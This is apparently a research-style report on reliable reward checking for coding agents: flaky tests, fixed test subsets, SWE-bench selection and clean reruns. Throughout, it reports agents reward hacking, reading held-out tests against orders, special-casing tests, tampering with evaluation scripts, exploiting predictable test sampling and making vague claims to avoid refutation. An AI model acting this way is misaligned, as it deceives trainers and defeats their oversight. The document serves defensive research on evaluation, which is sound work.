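Environment differences often produce the same wrong result every time. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 23 of the 1,929 patches (1.19%) got a different verdict from the one in the archive. Each disagreement appeared in all six reruns on the first machine, so retrying there would not have resolved any of them. Nine came from tests that fetch a web page, which the rerun's containers could not reach. Seven arose because the benchmark's maintainers had since dropped a required test. The other seven disappeared on a second machine and remain unexplained.

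A checker can also pass the reference fix and still reject other correct patches. Ding and colleagues built an offline store of Go libraries containing the versions that each reference fix needs. With this store, the reference fix passed on all 11 tasks they tested, but six of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted failed. On one task, patches from three models had each added a library version that the store lacked. All six failed patches passed once the researchers supplied the libraries each patch needed. The team chose these tasks because their fixes change library versions, so six in 15 is not a general rate.

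Machine load affects test results mainly when it pushes a test over a limit. Ding and colleagues cut each container from four processors to a quarter of one, and the majority verdict changed only for the two patches that were already unstable, but no run reached its time limit. When Yuan and colleagues doubled the number of sandboxes on one machine from 128 to 256, the average time to compute a reward rose from 8.5 to 24 seconds, which would exceed a 20-second limit. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic varied the resources available to agents on a benchmark. Scores differed by six percentage points between the smallest and largest allocations, and allowing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures.

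### What each remedy lets through

| Remedy | Extra test runs | False claims it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retry failures and accept any pass | Failing tests only | Those where the failures are intermittent |
| Quarantine known flaky tests | None once the list exists | Those where only listed tests fail |
| Repeat the baseline run and compare failure rates | The suite several times per task, plus repeats of failing tests | Those where a test fails only slightly more often than before |
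| Score only tests that were stable in the baseline | The suite several times per task | Those where only unstable or new tests fail |

The easiest remedy is to rerun a failed test and accept it if any repeat passes. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) describes this common rule. With f = 0.1% and independent failures, a single retry cuts the chance of a false accusation in a full run of 2,000 tests from 86% to 0.2%.

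However, this rule can also hide intermittent faults in the program. If a test fails with probability p each time it runs, the rule reports a failure only when all m runs fail, which happens with probability p^m. SAP repeats a failing test three times, for four runs in all, and Facebook allows up to ten runs.

| How often the test fails | Caught with one run | With four runs | With ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
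| Half the time | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Nine times in ten | 90% | 66% | 35% |
| Every time | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Berndt and colleagues labeled 36 of the 559 flaky-test reports (6%) as caused by defects in the database itself. If an agent adds a timing bug, sees the tests pass once and reports that they passed, its report is true. Excusing a later failure may therefore be right for a claim check, but it would be wrong for the task reward because the patch is faulty.

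Comparing failure rates before and after the patch catches more of these faults. Suppose a test passes in all 20 runs on the original code and fails in six of ten runs on the patched code. If the patch had made no difference, all six failures would land in the ten patched runs only about once in 2,800 cases. The accept-any-pass rule would count this test as passing, whereas the comparison points clearly to the patch. Fail-to-pass tests should fail on the original code, so they need a baseline on the reference fix instead. They also need one because, as *REAP* (2026) warns, a temporary infrastructure fault can cause a flaky test to enter a benchmark as a fail-to-pass test.

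Quarantine prevents false accusations based on the listed tests, but the checker then misses real failures in them. Even if only five of 2,000 tests are excluded, a patch to concurrency or networking code may break only quarantined tests, because flaky tests tend to cover that code. Yuan and colleagues' results give an idea of how many bad patches excluding tests can let through. Their sandbox could not run some tests properly, so they left these out or counted them as passed. For two agents, the sandbox then accepted seven and 11 of the patches that the standard containers had rejected, or 1.6% and 3.6%.

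Scoring only stable tests also excludes any test without a baseline, including those the agent wrote. Dropping unstable tasks, as Badertdinov and colleagues do, avoids blind spots in the remaining tasks but gives the agent less practice on the kinds of code that produce flaky tests.

A checker can combine these methods by treating a failure as provisional. It repeats the failing test, then runs it in the suite's normal order, then runs it in a copy of the agent's container. If the results are a mix of passes and failures, the checker should compare them with the baseline before excusing the failures.

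### What false accusations could teach an agent

Prime Intellect warns that when tests reject a correct fix, "the model gets punished for correct work", and Ding and colleagues make a similar point about offline graders. Both describe the task reward, and neither measured whether false accusations make agents less honest.

Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fix the bug and truthfully report that all tests pass. With correct checking, every advantage is zero. If a flaky failure cuts one rollout's reward from 1 to 0, its advantage is −0.875 and each of the others gets +0.125. Training then discourages whatever that rollout did, including its honest report.

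We can only guess what an agent would learn from many such errors. Random flaky failures would partly cancel out between truthful rollouts that make the same claim, but not between an agent that writes "all tests pass" and one that writes "the tests look good", because a rerun can contradict only the first. If the trainer penalizes contradicted claims and lets vague ones through, a 10% rate of false accusations would regularly penalize agents for being specific. Training might therefore push agents towards vague reports or saying nothing about tests.

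Consistent environment errors could have a stronger effect, since they hit the same kind of patch every time. With an offline store like the one Ding and colleagues built, an agent might learn to avoid adding libraries, even when a new library is the best fix.

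## Rewarding agents on a fixed subset of tests

Many training systems choose a few tests once per task and score every rollout of that task on this fixed subset for the whole run. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, runs programs in the language Q against at most five test cases, with a limit of ten seconds. Together AI may have fixed DeepSWE's sample of tests in the same way, but doesn't say so.

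A small, fixed set of tests is faster to run and easier to keep reliable. Running 15 tests 50 times each to find flaky ones takes 750 test runs, while doing the same for a suite of 2,000 tests takes 100,000. A fixed set also normally gives the same patch the same reward each time, so researchers can repeat an experiment or compare two training runs.

### Fixed subsets and fresh draws

A fixed subset also makes rewards comparable within a group. Suppose all eight rollouts submit the same faulty patch, which fails 20 of 2,000 tests, and the checker draws a fresh sample of 100 tests for each one. Each sample has a 64% chance of including a failing test, so typically five rollouts get 0 and three get 1. The three then have an advantage of +0.625 and the five −0.375, although their patches are identical. With a fixed subset, all eight get the same reward, so the group has no effect on training.

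However, a fixed subset either always catches a given fault or never does. DeepSWE's training ran for 200 steps of 64 tasks each, drawn from Together AI's 4,500 training problems, so each problem came up about three times. Suppose four of a problem's eight rollouts break the same single test each time, for 12 faulty rollouts in all, and the checker runs 5% of the suite.

| How the checker chooses the 5% | Chance of catching at least one of the 12 |
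|---|---|
| Once per task | 5% |
| Once per group, shared by its eight rollouts | 14% |
| Separately for each rollout | 46% |

All three methods catch 0.6 of the 12 on average. The fixed subset catches all 12 for 5% of such faults and none for the other 95%, so the agent never loses any reward for that 95%.

Drawing the tests once per group is a useful compromise. If the draw includes the broken test, the four faulty rollouts all score below the four good ones, and otherwise all eight score the same. No faulty rollout gains an advantage over another through luck, and the tests change the next time the task comes up. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which rewards programs for running fast, also uses a single test case for all the rollouts in a group when measuring their speed.

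### Choosing the hardest tests

DeepCoder, released in April 2025, is a model that solves self-contained programming problems. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained it on 24,000 problems, keeping only those whose official solution passed every test. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, a program earned a reward only if it passed the problem's 15 hardest tests within 6 to 12 seconds. The team judged a test's difficulty by the length of its input. The Decoder's *Deepcoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3 mini performance with a smaller footprint* adds that the limit of 15 applied to problems with many tests, so the team would have run every test for problems with fewer.

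The reward was all or nothing. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* explains that this was meant to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling only the simple cases.

Long inputs help expose slow programs, but many bugs appear only on short inputs. Suppose a problem asks for the largest difference between neighbouring numbers in a list. A program that crashes only on a one-number list will pass 15 tests with thousands of numbers each. If the full suite includes a one-number list, the claim "all tests pass" is false, but DeepCoder's rule would still reward the program every time.

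Xiaomi measured difficulty instead of inferring it from length. For *MiMo* (2025), a small reasoning model, several models attempted each problem many times, and the team grouped the tests by how often the attempts passed them. The team then tried two ways of scoring a program:

- Under the strict scheme, a program earns the points for a difficulty level only if it passes every test at that level and at all easier ones.
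- Under the soft scheme, each level's points are divided equally among its tests, and the program earns the share for every test it passes.

Suppose the easy tests are worth 20 points in total, the medium ones 30 and the hard ones 50. A program that fails one of ten medium tests and passes everything else gets 20 points under the strict scheme and 97 under the soft one. The aim is to give the model something to learn from on problems it can't yet solve completely. The International Olympiad in Informatics also gives contestants points for parts of a problem. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) uses a similar method, which labels tests by difficulty based on three models' solutions and gives harder tests more weight.

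Partial credit has no place in a claim check, since a program that scores 97 still fails a test.

Pass rates could also help a trainer choose a fixed subset, since tests that often fail are more likely to expose a bad patch. But a trainer would do better to choose tests that together reject as many known faulty patches as possible, because the 15 tests with the lowest pass rates may all fail for the same reason, such as a slow algorithm.

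Xiaomi built a separate system to run large numbers of tests in parallel, so MiMo's grading didn't depend on dropping tests, even though some problems had hundreds. In a five-step trial, the training system was already 1.99 times as fast as a simple baseline before the team moved reward computation into the background, and 2.09 times as fast afterwards. There is less reason to use a small subset when tests can run while the model generates other rollouts.

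### Tests chosen from the human fix

SWE-bench chooses tests based on the developer's code change, not the agent's. Each task comes from a pull request, a set of edits that a developer submitted to fix an issue. The benchmark runs only the test files that the pull request modified. If the developer fixed the date parser and edited `test_parser.py`, the benchmark runs only `test_parser.py` on every agent's patch.

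These files are likely to test the reported bug, but they may not cover everything an agent changed. An agent that fixes the parser by rewriting `days.py` could break tests in `test_days.py`, and the benchmark would still accept the patch. Ceka and colleagues found that OpenHands can edit many more files than developers do for the same task. Safe selection would choose tests based on each agent's own patch. The tests would then differ between rollouts, but the rewards would remain comparable because the skipped tests' results are already known.

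Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how many bad patches the rule lets through. They took the patches that SWE-bench had accepted from three tools on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each patch, they ran all the developers' test files once with the patch and once with the human fix, and looked for tests that passed with the human fix but failed with the patch. They repeated those tests 20 times with the human fix to remove flaky ones, and ignored failures that concerned only coding style, such as trailing spaces.

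| Tool | Accepted patches | Of these, failed the wider tests | Tasks solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% → 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% → 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% → 49.2% |

On average, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed, and the share of tasks solved fell by 4.5 percentage points. One issue in the web framework Django required session data to be encoded in an older format. CodeStory's patch passed the tests in the files that the developer had modified. But it failed a test in another file that checked the function for decoding the old format, because the encoding and decoding functions no longer matched.

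Wang and colleagues didn't study the agents' reports about their work. But if every agent had reported "no regressions", about one in 13 reports would have been false, and SWE-bench's tests would have contradicted none of them.

#### Faults that no developer test covers

Wang and colleagues also asked a language model to write new tests that would distinguish each accepted patch from the human fix. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Rerunning the developers' tests had already exposed 11 of the 77.

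The remaining faults matter for the task reward, but they don't make "all tests pass" false.

### What systematic errors do to training

A fixed subset of tests misses the same faulty patches every time, so its errors are systematic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, explains that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one.

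In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a setting where they could control every error. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with accurate rewards. The researchers then repeated the training with a different fault in the checker each time.

| Fault in the checker | Result |
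|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers, or rejects 50% of right ones, at random | Slower learning, similar final score |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final score |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Learning stops at a lower score |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Learning stops at a lower score |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Score falls to nearly zero |

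Wrongly rejecting good answers did limited damage because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejection. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Wrongly accepting bad answers did more damage because once nearly every answer earned a reward, the rollouts in a group scored the same and the models had almost nothing to learn from.

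The difference between the two words comes from the behaviour that accompanies them. A model that begins with "Certainly" can still do the sum properly. A model rewarded for "python" learned to write code it couldn't run and then invent the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a pattern t:

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain t,

where A* is the advantage the output would have had with accurate rewards. If a pattern is common at the start and C(t) is negative, the checker reinforces bad answers and performance collapses. If C(t) is positive, performance usually levels off too early. A rare pattern with a negative C(t) tends to disappear.

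A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the damage after training. In one experiment, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, so that it accepted errors in only one direction. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the results after training were worse, especially for the larger model. A fixed subset of tests that misses 5% of the faulty patches an agent writes before training could likewise cause no harm or serious harm, depending on which patches it misses.

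Using the correct checker in one step out of ten recovered most of the lost performance where learning had stopped early. Preventing the collapse required it in every second step. The models usually kept producing the pattern that the faulty checker wrongly accepted, but learned to combine it with correct answers. Every answer then earned a reward in steps that used the faulty checker, so only the accurate steps affected training. The equivalent for a fixed subset of tests would be to run the full suite for every rollout in 20 steps out of 200, or in 100 steps if the subset's errors favour harmful behaviour.

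### What a stronger suite changed

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026), Zhang studied a real set of weak tests from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A separate project, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems, with rewards from either the original tests or the extra ones. The two versions were otherwise trained the same way, and each ran five times for 400 steps. Zhang registered the main comparison and its success criterion before collecting the data.

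Training on the weak tests produced 8.37 percentage points more reward than training on the stronger tests. On 292 problems that neither version had trained on, scored with the extra tests, the version trained on the stronger tests did better by only 0.20 points. The 95% upper limit on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. Strengthening the tests therefore removed the inflation in the training reward but hardly changed how well the model solved new problems.

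The weak tests did reward bad code. About 15% of the programs they accepted failed the extra tests, and this share barely changed during training. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs and found that 47.57% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, differences of convention or resource limits, so a larger suite also introduces errors. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed them.

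Training apparently didn't teach the model to write more wrongly rewarded code. Zhang found that untrained models already made most of the same recurring mistakes, which the weak tests failed to catch. Two other small models gave similar results, and extending their training to 800 steps showed no increase in wrongly rewarded code, although the evidence was weak for one of them.

These findings are less alarming than the arithmetic results, probably because the errors had less in common. "Certainly" worked on every sum, so a model only had to learn it once. A gap in one MBPP problem's tests lets a particular wrong program earn reward on that problem, but the model gains little from it elsewhere. A fixed subset of tests in a large repository could resemble either case. The damage may be small if the subset misses scattered bugs, but if it always leaves out regression tests for other modules,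 an agent could benefit on many tasks from not checking those modules. Neither study trained agents on whole repositories or rewarded claims about tests.

A trainer can look for weak subsets in advance. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. This share predicted where the wrongly given rewards would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Fixing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about half of these rewards. For a repository task, the trainer could sample a few patches, run both the fixed subset and the full suite on them, and add tests wherever the two disagree.

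### Replaying a test that exposed another attempt

A fixed subset of tests can be changed after it has missed something. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to reuse what the audit of one attempt reveals. The aim was to find faulty solutions that coding benchmarks had accepted.

In a full audit, a language model reads the task and one accepted attempt, looks for requirements the attempt may violate, and writes tests for them. The audit keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it and the attempt fails it. Another model then checks that the task asks for what the test requires. A test that survives is called a witness. These audits refuted 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 accepted attempts from five benchmarks. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on the DeepSWE benchmark, which is separate from Together AI's training run.

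Auditing every attempt is expensive, and many attempts at a task fail for the same reason. The cheaper version works as follows:

1. A model compares the task with its existing tests and writes new ones for anything they leave out. Attempts that fail these tests are out.
2. The system picks one of the remaining attempts at random and audits it in full.
3. If the audit produces a witness, the system runs that test on all the remaining attempts and removes those that fail. If not, it removes only the audited attempt, as clean.
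4. It returns to step 2 until no attempts remain or the budget runs out.

On three of the benchmarks, with three audits per task, this method found 72.4% of the attempts that the individual audits had refuted, at 15.4% of the cost. The tests from step 1 found only 13.4% by themselves, so most of the benefit came from looking at real attempts.

Replaying witnesses was also much stricter than auditing attempts individually. It refuted 1,863 attempts, of which the individual audits had refuted only 49.2%. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions. A witness may test behaviour that the description only implies, and the system replays it on every attempt without checking whether the failure is fair. At that precision, replayed witnesses would be a poor basis for penalties without further review.

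Replaying is simpler and safer for claims about existing tests because no model has to write a test or interpret a vague task description. Suppose four of the eight rollouts in a group break the same test and falsely claim that everything passes. If the trainer fully reruns one rollout chosen at random, it catches 0.5 false claims on average. If it also replays any failing test on the other seven rollouts, it catches two on average, with a few extra test runs. Replaying catches no additional false claims when each rollout breaks a different test.

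The trainer can then add the failing test to the subset for that task, so that later rollouts are scored on it too. It should do this only between groups, or rescore the whole group, because rollouts scored on different tests are not comparable.

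## How an agent can learn and exploit which tests are checked

When a check runs only some of the tests, training can push an agent towards breaking the others. A patch that breaks only unchecked tests gets the same reward as a good one, so training can reinforce this behaviour even if the agent never reasons about the check. An agent can also reason about the grader, for instance by looking for a file that lists the tests it checks. Hiding the sample stops an agent from finding it this way, but the rewards can still reinforce breaking unchecked tests.

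### Selection without reasoning

Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's faulty patches breaks only unchecked tests. Those patches earn full reward, while all other faulty patches earn nothing. If each training step raises the odds that a faulty patch breaks only unchecked tests by 5%, such patches make up about 12% of faulty patches after 100 steps and 95% after 200. The 5% is invented, but the odds would compound at any rate above zero.

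Selection can also discourage an agent from running tests, because running them takes effort. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small coding agent with a reward that shrinks when a successful attempt runs long. A successful attempt of n tokens (the word fragments a model writes) earns 1 − α ln(n/N) once n exceeds an allowance N. With N = 10,000 and α = 0.1, an agent that spends 2,000 tokens beyond the allowance on rerunning neighbouring tests loses 0.018 of its reward. If the trainer never checks those tests, the agent gets nothing in return. In this case the length penalty was too weak to discourage testing. The share of attempts in which the agent verified its work rose from 53.4% before training to 94.3% after it, which suggests that testing added more to the reward than the penalty took away.

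*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models selection mathematically. In its main example, 30% of tasks cannot be solved. The simulated agent can make an honest effort, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report the problem, and concealed cheating starts at 1% of attempts. After the trainer introduces a penalty, honest effort becomes dominant on the solvable tasks and concealed cheating becomes dominant on the unsolvable ones. Correct reports become dominant on the unsolvable tasks only if the reward for them exceeds a threshold. The agent can distinguish the tasks it can solve from those it can't, but it does not reason about the penalty.

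The closest experiment to an agent learning a checking schedule comes from cryptography. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Eavesdropping in BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026), three simple learning programs played an eavesdropper on a simulated key exchange of ten blocks. Taking too much in an early block put the later ones at risk, but the last block carried no such risk. All three programs learned to take more in that block, between 1.3 and 2.5 times their earlier average. The increase disappeared when the researchers randomised the end point so that the programs could not tell which block was the last.

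No published experiment appears to show a coding agent learning which tests a trainer samples. The idea that an agent could learn and exploit this is an inference from results like these and from how reinforcement learning works.

### Reasoning about the grader

Much better evidence shows that agents use information about the grader when they can see it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) left each task's held-out tests and reference solution in a folder the agent could open, with a note explaining what the files were. They ran five agents on 89 tasks. Without any warning against it, GPT-5.6 Sol read the tests in 34.5% of its runs and GLM-5.2 in 44.9%. An instruction not to open solution or test files cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to zero. Even when explicitly ordered not to read the folder, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened files in it in 16.3% of runs.

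After running scripts from the folder under the same order, GLM-5.2 argued in its written reasoning that the order covered reading the scripts but not running them. In a run without any warning, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full reference solution, used the solution, and disclosed this in its final report.

Agents also fit their code to tests they can see. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) aimed to measure this without having to judge intent. They altered tests to contradict the task description and told agents to follow the description, so any pass is a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. The four newer models that Roth and colleagues tried on the benchmark in 2026 cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks.

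Cheating rates depend heavily on the set-up. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) used the benchmark's shorter programming problems, where one wrong expected value led Claude Sonnet 5.5 to cheat on 43% of tasks and Opus 5.5 on 5.6%. In 16 of the 55 cheats Ghosh collected, the agent wrote the special case into its first version of the code, before running any test. Only one of 570 transcripts contained a remark that the task looked like a test. The transcripts did not include the models' private thinking, so these cheats could come from a habit that training reinforced or from reasoning that nobody saw.

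### A fixed subset becomes known through reward

An agent scored on the same tests throughout training can learn to exploit them without reading them, because it is rewarded for any code that passes them, even if that code fails other tests.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far results on known tests can differ from results on unseen ones. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel, with an average of 59 visible tests each. Another 93 tests per task stayed hidden. The visible tests cover one feature at a time, such as sorting or joining tables in a database, and the hidden ones combine features. The measure is simply

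gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code's gap between visible and hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how it searched for solutions. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. When asked for a compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

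Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap, but it also includes honest failures. An agent can build each feature correctly and still make a mistake in how the features interact. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), which presents a benchmark of long programming projects, describes such a case. Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test for a page-layout program but sized floating elements wrongly. Only two public tests covered floating layouts, compared with 22 hidden tests. If the agent reported that all the public tests passed, its report was true.

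A trainer can compare failure rates more fairly by setting aside a random tenth of the suite and never using it in rewards. Because the split is random, an agent that has not adapted to the rewarded tests should fail both parts at about the same rate. If the set-aside tests begin to fail more often than the rest during training, the agent has probably adapted to the rewarded tests. The trainer can then fix this by changing the rewarded subset between groups.

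A fixed subset of tests misses fewer of the agent's shortcuts when those shortcuts depend on exact inputs. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a manual check of 700 programs from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty contained a hacking pattern, mostly memorised sample inputs and outputs, and 59 of the 60 failed every hidden test. Even a small sample of the hidden tests would have caught nearly all of them.

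### Samples an agent can read or predict

If the list of sampled tests is stored in the agent's container, results like those of Roth and colleagues suggest that some agents will read it. Drawing the sample only after the agent submits its work avoids this, because there is no list to find while the agent is working.

A random draw can still be predictable. Programs often start their random number generator from a fixed number, or seed, so that results can be repeated. If the seed comes from the task's name, the trainer checks the same 100 tests in every rollout of that task. If the seed comes from the patch, an agent that knows the rule could work out the draw and make harmless edits until it misses the failing test. The trainer should generate the seed outside the agent's container after submission and record it so that the check can be repeated.

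*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, four of which an auditor checks. One scripted strategy is to report honestly in the checked rounds and exaggerate in the rest. The auditor finds errors when the schedule is secret but none when the company knows it, even if the four rounds were drawn at random. Nothing in the simulation learns, so it shows only what an agent could gain from knowing the schedule.

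With the same numbers, keeping the schedule secret is much less effective against a company that exaggerates rarely. A company that exaggerates in one round goes undetected two times in three, while one that exaggerates in eight goes undetected only if the auditor happens to pick the other four, a chance of one in 495.

Two papers propose making checks unpredictable, but neither tests this on a coding agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a small test world where the agent loses 30 points for stepping on a certain tile, but only if a supervisor is present, and suggests randomised inspections as a remedy. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for long-running assistants, randomises which claims it audits because a predictable audit is useless against an agent that games it.

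A trainer usually doesn't need to hide the whole suite from the agent. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, because agents use tests to find their mistakes. Making the tests read-only restored the ordinary scores and prevented edits to the tests, but agents could still write special cases for them. A trainer who checks a sample of the tests can leave the full suite visible and hide only which tests will be drawn. The agent then keeps the feedback and has no reason to favour one test over another unless some are more likely to be drawn.

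The trainer also does not need to hide that checks take place. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh added one sentence to Sonnet 5.5's instructions on the same 60 impossible tasks. The number of cheats fell from 22 to 8 when the sentence announced an AI reviewer, to 6 when it said "This session is recorded", and to 1 when it told the model not to write special cases for tests. Passes on ordinary tasks did not change. But Ghosh tested a finished model. In a long training run, an agent might learn to ignore a notice about a check that rarely affects its reward.

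### When the patch decides which tests run

Selection tools run the tests that a patch can affect. Because the agent writes the patch, it has some control over which tests are run to check its work, even if it has no information about test selection.

Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, while moving an old Java application to newer software, upgraded the Guice library from version 2.0 to 5.1 without being asked. The upgrade changed how the application routed two web requests. Another agent made the same upgrade, but compared the application's behaviour with the original, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade. Trackers that follow only the project's own source files, as many do, would have skipped the tests that could expose the fault.

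Nothing suggests that GPT-6 Astra was trying to avoid a check. But if a training run used such a tracker, an agent would lose reward for breaking the routing by editing source code, but not for breaking it through a library upgrade. Over many tasks, training would favour upgrades over edits, even if the agent had not at first been trying to avoid the check. The same could happen with settings, data files or any other dependency the tracker misses.

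Two defences follow from earlier results. The checker can run the full suite whenever a patch touches something the tracker does not cover, and it can give every supposedly unaffected test a small chance of selection. The trainer can also record what kinds of file the agent's patches change and watch for a trend, which requires no test runs. If the share of patches that alter library versions or settings rises from 3% to 15% while the tasks stay the same, the agent may be shifting towards changes the tracker does not cover. The trend may have a harmless explanation, so the trainer should run the full suite on a sample of those patches to find out.

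The selection must also run on the trainer's side. If the checker reads the test runner's collection settings from the agent's files, a patch can remove a test from the pool before sampling. One of the 17 detectors that Kim and colleagues use flags patches or commands that change which tests the runner collects.

### Changes to the tests or their surroundings

An agent can also make a test pass by changing the test, the test runner or something either relies on. The Qwen team at Alibaba catalogued such behaviour in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), based on an automated review of attempts at training tasks by one of its models. Of these attempts, 59.99% passed.

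| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Writing a patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.32% | 72.34% |
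| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |

Attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average, perhaps because the team had already blocked the easiest methods, or because agents tamper more when a task is too hard for them. The table shows only associations, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. Attempts that retrieved the solution had the highest pass rate. Rerunning tests doesn't detect this, because a copied patch works and the agent's report that all tests pass is true.

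The team then trained with a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and penalises suspicious behaviour. Between training rounds, a reviewing agent looked for new tricks, which the team added to the monitor's list. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed with the help of a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a trainer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated.

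That experiment supports watching how an agent works, but it did not involve sampling tests. The same monitor assigned the penalties and produced the final count, so some of the fall could come from shortcuts it no longer detected, although that alone would not easily explain the rise in clean passes.

#### A clean rerun

The defence against tampering is to run the tests somewhere the agent has never been. The verifiers in *Multi-step SWE* treat the agent's code as potentially hostile, and *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system whose developers found agents editing test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of attempts before they added defences, reverts those edits. A claim checker can combine the two approaches:

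1. Start a new container from the original repository and apply the agent's source changes.
2. Restore the original tests, shared test helpers and test-runner settings.
3. Rebuild the program from source and ignore any compiled files the agent left behind.
4. Run it under a user account that can neither read the expected results nor write the final score.
5. Count the tests that ran and compare the number with the number expected.

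Step 2 has to cover more than the sampled tests. Kim and colleagues distinguish edits to files that the grader later overwrites, which cannot change the score, from edits to other existing tests, which remain in place during grading and can hide a regression. If a checker restored only the 100 test files in its sample, an edit to a helper that all of them import could still change every result.

Restoring the original tests can make a true report look false, because the agent may have rewritten an outdated test for good reason and reported truthfully that the new version passes. Where the two versions differ, the checker should run both. The result from the agent's version shows whether the report is true, and the result from the original can show whether the agent weakened the test.

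Zeng and colleagues give no reward if fewer tests run than expected, so an agent gains nothing by stopping a test from running. In a claim check, a missing result does not refute the claim, so the trainer can instead withhold the reward for a confirmed claim until the test has run.

Clean reruns seem to work well against the tampering researchers have looked for. In *FrogNano*, simple rules flagged 546 of 2,499 attempts, but model judges confirmed attempted hacks in roughly 2% to 3% of attempts at each stage of training, so most of the flagged behaviour was legitimate. The paper's main text reports no successful hacks, although an appendix includes one labelled as confirmed and effective, in which the agent's patch nearly matches the reference fix. In *ANTE* (2026), where rewards came from hidden tests in a fresh container, none of the 2,442 commands that touched test files during training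 was reward hacking. Penalising every test edit would therefore mostly punish ordinary work.

### Claims too vague to refute

An agent can avoid refutation by making vaguer claims, without changing any files. For example, it can report that "most tests pass", which stays true until half of them fail, instead of "all 2,000 tests pass", which is false if even one fails. Penalising only contradicted claims would therefore push agents towards vague reports. False accusations from flaky tests might have the same effect.

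One remedy is the list of results that an agent submits before the draw. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) uses a shorter form, in which the agent must end its report with a line that names the test command and states "passed" or "failed". The checker compares this line with a protected record of the last test run on the final code and with its own rerun of the tests. A report that omits the line or claims both outcomes scores zero.

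The task is designed to tempt an agent into a false claim. Any correct solution passes 16 of the 17 visible tests and fails the last one because its data contradict the written rules, so the only truthful report is "failed". Before using the checker, Ghosh tried it on two honest solutions, which scored 1, and 22 scripted cheats, which all scored 0. Claude Opus 5.5 then passed all 16 attempts. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 0 on all three attempts because its code was wrong, but it truthfully reported "failed" in two of them. A trainer would want to score the code and the report separately, because otherwise the small model would learn nothing from its truthful reports.

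The checker covers only the required line, so an agent could write "failed" there and play the failure down in the rest of the report. Ghosh also notes that the evidence comes from ordinary attempts, and that an agent trained against the checker might find gaps in it.

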